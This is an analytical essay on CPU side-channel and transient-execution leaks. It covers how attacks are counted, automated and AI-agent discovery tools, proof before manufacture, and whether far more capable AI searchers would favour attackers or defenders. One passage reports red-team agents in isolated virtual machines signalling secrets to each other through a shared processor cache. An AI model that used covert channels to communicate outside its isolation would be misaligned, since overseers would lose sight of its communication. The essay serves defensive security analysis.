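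Later attacks fit the framework. GoFetch combines a shared cache with a flow of information from secret values to the prefetcher. FLOP and Branch Target Reuse add access violations caused by wrong predictions. This supports the view that the number of attacks grows much faster than the number of causes, but only to a limited extent, because the four causes are so broad that it's hard to imagine a leak that fits none of them. Even if the set of causes is finite, the number of flaws may not be, because designers can introduce the same kind of information flow in every new predictor. Ramhöj Holtryd herself notes that new attacks keep weakening existing defences.

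### Comparing reported attacks

Branch Privilege Injection reads memory about 700 times as fast as Branch Target Reuse. The two attacks use different mechanisms, and their rates depend on the processor, the software under attack and how much the researchers optimized for speed, so the difference doesn't mean that processors became safer between 2025 and 2026.

Fayolle and colleagues examined this problem for side channels in general. They began with 114 papers from leading security and architecture conferences between 2014 and 2024 and narrowed them to 83. They checked each for 19 possible flaws in its evaluation, such as a missing error rate, an unfair comparison or tests on a single machine. The average paper had 5.72 flaws. One researcher assessed each paper and another checked the assessment. They resolved unclear cases in the paper's favor.

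Even the error rate depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a sender transmits 10101010, and the receiver misses the first bit and picks up a stray 1 at the end, so it records 01010101. Comparing the messages position by position gives eight errors out of eight, or 100%. Counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one message into the other gives two, or 25%. Fayolle and colleagues found papers that used each method and others that did not specify one.

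A raw transmission rate can also overstate how much information gets through. If each bit has an independent 20% chance of arriving wrong, it carries at most 1 − *H*(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits of information, where *H*(0.2) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability 0.2. A channel that sends 100 kilobits per second with this error rate therefore delivers at most 28 kilobits of reliable information per second, less than an error-free channel that sends 40 kilobits per second.

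The review excludes papers that deal only with Spectre, Meltdown and similar attacks, because these attacks reuse existing side channels and researchers evaluate them differently. Its average of 5.72 flaws therefore can't be applied directly to the attacks on Apple's predictors or to Branch Target Reuse. The warning about comparing figures from different machines still applies to them. A reported rate is good evidence that an attack worked in the conditions described, but it is unreliable for ranking attacks or tracking progress.

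Attacks are also hard to count. Fayolle and colleagues had to merge similar attacks from the same paper because some papers were unclear about how many attacks were tested.

### Why a count cannot measure the supply

Even a perfect count of discoveries would not show how many channels remain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new processors add 4 usable channels each year, and that researchers find a third of the stock each year and manufacturers close what they find. The stock settles at 12, where the 4 channels closed each year match the 4 added. In general, if new processors add *a* channels each year and manufacturers close a fraction *f* of the stock, the stock settles at *a*/*f*.

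If researchers double their efforts and the share closed rises to two thirds, the stock falls towards 4 ÷ ⅔ = 6 and levels off there. If the share instead remains one third but no new channels arrive, the stock shrinks towards zero. The table shows the stock at the start of each year, with the number found and closed during the year in brackets.

| Year | Nothing changes | Search doubles | Arrivals end |
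|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (4) | 12 (8) | 12 (4) |
| 2 | 12 (4) | 8 (5.3) | 8 (2.7) |
| 3 | 12 (4) | 6.7 (4.4) | 5.3 (1.8) |
| 4 | 12 (4) | 6.2 (4.1) | 3.6 (1.2) |
| Long run | 12 (4) | 6 (4) | 0 (0) |

In the long run, researchers find four channels a year whether the remaining stock is 12 or 6, so the steady count reflects how many new channels arrive, not how many remain. When the search doubles, discoveries jump to eight in the first year, which could look like a wave of new flaws even though the stock is falling. Fayolle and colleagues write that research on side channels has grown exceptionally fast in recent years, so more searching could also explain a rising number of attacks. A lasting fall in discoveries while the search continued at full strength would be better evidence that the supply was running out.

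Actual processors differ from the model, mostly in ways that leave more channels open. Finding a channel doesn't close it on chips already sold. The M1 still has its prefetcher, and M1 owners depend on each program's developers to work around it. A faulty repair can leave an old channel open or create another. The number of new channels also need not stay at four, since it depends on how many designs manufacturers introduce and how carefully they check them.

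The model also describes the number of channels, whereas manufacturers decide which optimizations to build. They could keep adding optimizations without adding channels if they made sure that each new one came without a usable channel. The M3 is a partial example, because it has the same kind of prefetcher as the M1 but lets a cryptographic program turn it off while handling secrets. *FLOP* reported that the data-independent timing mode also turns off the value predictor, but software vendors have to adopt the mode, and in a browser a whole web page may be confidential.

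## Whether a far more capable searcher changes the answer

A more intelligent attacker cannot use a channel that does not exist. For example, if an adder takes one cycle for every pair of operands, its timing carries no information about them, however cleverly somebody analyses the measurements.

Such guarantees depend on facts about the chip, but designers usually establish them for a model of it. The induction over switches, for instance, fails if the chip has hidden state that another domain can change and that nobody has listed. Any such state is there from the time the chip is built, so a better searcher can only find it sooner. The flaw in Intel's branch barrier had existed on some cores for about three years when Wikner reported it.

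### How intelligence speeds up a search

Random testing rarely finds a leak that appears only under an unusual condition. Suppose a multiplier is faster only when one operand has a particular 64-bit value. A tester who tries 4,500 random operands per second will hit that value about once in 130 million years, and a million machines would still need 130 years. Someone who knows how designers build multipliers would try 0 and 1 first and might find the shortcut within seconds. Similarly, Apple's prefetcher reacts only to values that look like pointers, so GoFetch depended on someone thinking to supply such values.

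According to *Revizor* (2023), researchers found most microarchitectural vulnerabilities by hand, using public documentation, patents and laborious experiments, a process that is "inevitably incomplete". Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that discovery has been limited by how many papers, patents and lists of known chip errors a person can read and apply. A language model could read all of them and then try thousands of variations. Arteris sells tools for checking the security of chip designs, so it has an interest in the warning, but the argument fits past discoveries. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues made their 2021 forecast by reading old research papers, and at least two of their seven classes were later found in Apple's chips.

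Reading can only suggest where to look for leakage channels. Someone still has to run the experiment on the chip. A brilliant experimenter needs fewer measurements than a mediocre one, but each measurement takes just as long.

### Automated searches of closed chips

Automated discovery began without language models. According to Lyu and colleagues, ABSynthe (2020) used experiments on finished chips to construct side-channel attacks, and Osiris (2021) generated and tested instruction sequences to find timing channels. Such tools were slow, and Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues wrote in *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) that slow testing for speculative leaks had so far "prevented the discovery of new classes of leakage".

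Two years later, *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster tool that tests the boundaries between security domains. It runs random code in two domains, such as two virtual machines, and switches between them. It repeats each program with 50 sets of data and looks for two sets that the observer can tell apart even though a model of the known leaks predicts they should look the same. Such a pair is, in effect, a violation of a leakage contract that covers two domains.

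Noise makes this comparison difficult, because switching domains triggers undocumented microcode whose effects vary from run to run. The tool therefore compares how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that one set of data produces outcome P in 12 of 15 runs and outcome Q in 3, while another produces P in 9 and Q in 6. The averages are 10.5 and 4.5, and the tool calculates

χ² = 1.5²/10.5 + 1.5²/4.5 ≈ 0.71,

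which chance could easily produce. If the proportions stayed the same over 320 runs, χ² would be about 15.2, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the tool increases the number of runs from 15 towards 320 only when the first 15 already look suspicious, so it would probably discard this case. It accepts such misses because repeating every test 320 times would leave time for far fewer programs.

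The researchers ran almost 30 million programs on three Intel and three AMD processors over 88 machine-days. The tool detected all six known types of leak that could occur in its setup and raised only two false alarms. It also found four new leaks. Two were on AMD's Zen 4, where one virtual machine could read data that another had recently used, and an ordinary program could read values that the kernel had recently written. The other two exposed processor settings that AMD doesn't consider sensitive and doesn't plan to protect, although it had previously claimed that its chips did not leak in this way.

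The two serious leaks are the best candidates for a new class discovered by an automated search. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls them "new speculative side channel attacks". The other two leaks are new instances of a known type. When Oleksenko and colleagues wrote their paper, they could not yet explain the leak their tool had found between virtual machines.

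The tool also misses some leaks. When the researchers repeated searches that had already found a leak, 4% of the repeats missed it. The tool cannot test programs that rewrite their own code, leaves out indirect jumps by default, and turns off interrupts to reduce noise. Branch Target Reuse depends on rewritten code and TONTOU on interrupts, so this version would probably have missed both. A more capable searcher could add those conditions and think of others that no current tool includes.

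*TREVEX* (2026), by Weber, Thomas and colleagues, describes a tool that looks for data unexpectedly passing from one context to another during transient execution. The tool needs neither the chip's design nor a model of its known leaks. The researchers tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. On AMD chips they found an attack called Floating Point Divider State Sampling, with which even a malicious website could read the operating system's data.

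They describe the attack as novel, but earlier work had already shown that a processor's divider could leak data, so it may be better to call it a new member of a known family. They also reported a way to inject false values into transient calculations, which they considered a new issue because it worked without the unusual inputs used before. AMD (2026) replied that the finding falls within a vulnerability recorded in 2021, whose description never required those inputs, and that its existing guidance still applies. The disagreement shows how much a count of "classes" depends on how broadly someone described the earlier flaw.

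### What language-model agents have found

Agents can already reproduce known attacks. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system that writes demonstration attacks so defenders can check whether a machine is vulnerable. In the best results, the system succeeded in every attempt at one Spectre variant and in 80% of attempts at Prime+Probe. Writing one successful program cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. The system relied on reference notes about each attack, and without them one model failed in all ten attempts. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

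Lyu and colleagues devised 26 tasks for their agents, which map closed chips. On the 16 tasks they could score on the XuanTie C910, a single agent succeeded in 17.5% of attempts and the full system in 81.3%. The full system divides the work among five roles and makes the agents state in advance which measurements would distinguish the possible explanations.

One test on a simulated processor shows why that rule matters. The agents had to find out whether the processor fetched data ahead of time. Reading memory in order took 6.91 cycles per cache line, and reading it in shuffled order took 15.78. Without the rule, the agents concluded that a prefetcher caused the difference, although the researchers had turned prefetching off. With the rule, they also checked whether a line that the program had never read was already in the cache. It was in at most 3 of 200 trials under each condition, so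 the agents correctly reported no sign of prefetching.

On a second commercial chip, SiFive's P550, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 tasks. One conclusion bears directly on time protection. None of the software methods the agents tried returned the branch predictor to its initial state, though an untried method might. Lyu and colleagues don't claim to have found a new channel. They used only one language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so the results don't show what a stronger model could do.

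Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, claim to have found new channels, but in an operating system rather than in a processor. Their agents found 39 previously unreported measurements that an ordinary iPhone app can make through 24 system interfaces. Even without the channels known from earlier iPhone research, the system identified which of 100 apps was in use with 95.0% accuracy and which of 100 websites with 90.1%.

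In that study, a language model read the system's documentation and proposed possible leaks, and a separate check rejected those that did not work. Commercial processors have much less documentation. The researchers excluded attacks that need direct access to microarchitectural state, and note that extending the method to them would require new measurements, noise models and checks. Their result is evidence that agents can discover channels where the interfaces are documented, but not that they can do so inside a closed chip.

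### Whether a frontier model has found a new class

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to credit a frontier model (one of the most capable language models of its time) with discovering a new class of processor leak. In mid-2026, Arteris noted that neither Anthropic's Claude Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced a finding comparable to Spectre or Meltdown, although Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. University researchers published both TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse.

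The absence of reports is weak evidence that no model has found one, because researchers normally keep a processor flaw private while the manufacturer prepares a fix. The leaks on Zen 4 stayed private for about 13 months, longer than Mythos had existed by the end of 2026.

The nearest public case involves a known channel. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines on the same computer to exchange secrets without a network or shared files, and the agents did so through the processor's cache. Researchers had demonstrated a similar covert channel between two of Amazon's virtual machines in 2017. The agents also signalled by competing for storage and processor time. In most tests, OpenAI had pointed them to the channel or given them a protocol, and it had supplied the source code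 of its infrastructure. The tests show that agents can exploit shared hardware when asked, but they don't show that agents can discover a channel on their own.

Models have also found flaws in software closer to the hardware. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind the startup software of most servers. Google's AI found the same flaw independently. The flaw is an ordinary programming error, not a timing channel. But a few months earlier, Arteris had listed this type of startup software among the areas where frontier models had found nothing, so such lists can go out of date within months.

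Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Must Prepare for AI Driven Hardware Exploitation* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will find weaknesses at every level, including hardware. TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, by contrast, argues that AI won't transform every field equally, and that side-channel analysis of cryptography is a very different challenge because cryptographic implementations are comparatively narrow. That may be true of a well-studied encryption routine, but is less convincing for a whole processor, whose predictors and buffers interact in ways that even careful manufacturers have missed.

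Arteris attributes the lack of hardware findings partly to a shortage of examples. It counts fewer than 900 archived designs in OpenCores, a collection of open-source hardware, compared with 395 million public software repositories on GitHub. This shortage could slow a model that learns from published designs. However, it doesn't prevent tests on finished chips, as TREVEX demonstrates, or stop a manufacturer from training or running a model on its own designs.

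### Testing and proof before manufacture

A manufacturer can inspect a design before any customer depends on it. In an interview with Stanford Engineering, a researcher described Symbolic QED, a method for finding logic errors in chip designs. In one month, it found every bug that earlier work had found in 60 months, along with some that were still in the chips. In its original form, it would not have found Spectre or Meltdown, because those attacks exploit features that work as designed. The researchers worked with a German group on a modified version, Unique Program Execution, which looks for ways to misuse legitimate features. The German group applied it to the kind of processor that might control a home security system.

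*Phantom Trails* (2025) tests a more complex design, the out-of-order research core BOOM. The tool runs random programs on a simulation built from the core's source code and looks for transient leaks. Within 24 hours, it reliably detected every Spectre and Meltdown variant known on that core. It did not need templates of known attacks, but the new leak it found was still a variant of Spectre. In this variant, which is specific to BOOM, training one instruction changes the prediction for a nearby branch that the attacker doesn't control.

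The researchers covered a larger core by testing instead of proving. LeaSyn proved its contracts for runs of any length, but only on small cores and without covering transient execution. Neither method has yet produced a proof that covers transient execution on a large commercial core, which would protect far more people than either result.

More capable AI could help most with this kind of proof. LeaSyn's proofs and the seL4 group's both require a lot of human work, and an AI system could do much of it. Nobody would have to trust the system, because a small program can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. But this check doesn't show whether the theorem describes the actual chip. If the model of the circuit leaves out power use, for example, the proof doesn't cover leaks through power use.

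### The same searcher on both sides

If attackers and manufacturers have equally capable AI systems, the manufacturer still has better access. It can simulate the design, as Wistoff and colleagues did with CVA6, while an outsider can only measure timings. But Arteris warns that chips contain many components from other companies, and that manufacturers need to know more about the security of what they buy. An attacker who steals the design also removes much of this difference in access.

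Attackers benefit from slow repairs. Oleksenko and colleagues reported their leaks in June 2024, and AMD's July 2025 guidance still required new microcode as well as updates to operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines. TONTOU took less time to repair. Digital Trends reported that Trujillo and Yan notified AMD and Intel in February 2026, and AMD's kernel patch was available when the attack became public in August. Arteris notes that many flaws cannot be fixed without replacing the chip.

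Anthropic predicted in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that powerful language models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because defenders will fix bugs before new code ships. It added that attackers might have the advantage at first. Both predictions were about software, but they probably apply more strongly to processors. Processors are hard to repair after manufacture, so checking a design beforehand is worth more, and the dangerous period lasts longer because people keep old chips for years. A cloud company that replaces its machines every five years will still have some unchecked processors almost five years after it buys the first checked ones.

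During that period, defenders can use measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as putting sensitive customers on separate machines. A company can apply these as soon as it suspects that attackers have become much better at finding leaks.

An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, so the manufacturer has to remove all of them. Suppose a new design contains ten flaws and the manufacturer has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It then has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of finding all ten, and about a 40% chance of missing at least one. Raising the detection rate to 99% reduces the chance of missing one or more to about 10%.

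The attacker's task is harder than this calculation suggests. The attacker must find a flaw that the manufacturer missed, and if both use similar systems, the remaining flaws will tend to be those that such systems struggle to find. The attacker must also be able to exploit the flaw despite existing protections, such as flushing. A proof makes the task harder still, because it rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, including those nobody has imagined.

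### Limits on any attacker

Published arguments about the limits of AI attackers mostly concern software. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that ensuring no path through a program leads to an exploitable state is equivalent to an undecidable problem. No procedure, including an AI, can solve such a problem correctly in every case.

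The limit does not settle much for processors. A chip has a finite number of states, so in principle a searcher could check them all, but a 32-kilobyte cache alone holds 262,144 bits, so it has 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible contents, far too many for any searcher to try. Both sides therefore have to reason about structure. The defender has more freedom in doing so, because an attacker has to work with the chip as it is, while a designer can choose a circuit that is easy to prove safe, such as one that resets everything by default.

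CSET also notes that most software flaws found each year are variants of known patterns and that entirely new classes are uncommon. The results of the automated processor searches fit this description fairly well. But the rarity of new classes offers little protection, because a variant that reads kernel memory is as useful to an attacker as a new class with the same effect.

Ge and colleagues' information-theoretic estimates of leakage already assume a receiver with unlimited computing power, so a superhuman attacker could not extract more information from the same measurements. It might still find a better way to encode messages or discover a source of information that the tests did not measure.

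A superhuman attacker could also exploit leaks too small for the tests to detect. Noise in some tests of CVA6's full reset could have hidden a leak of 30 millibits per symbol, though the tests provide no evidence that such a leak exists. If two cooperating programs alternate in turns of 10 milliseconds, one can send the other 50 symbols per second. Such a leak would then carry 1.5 bits per second, enough to transfer a 256-bit key in just under three minutes with ideal encoding.
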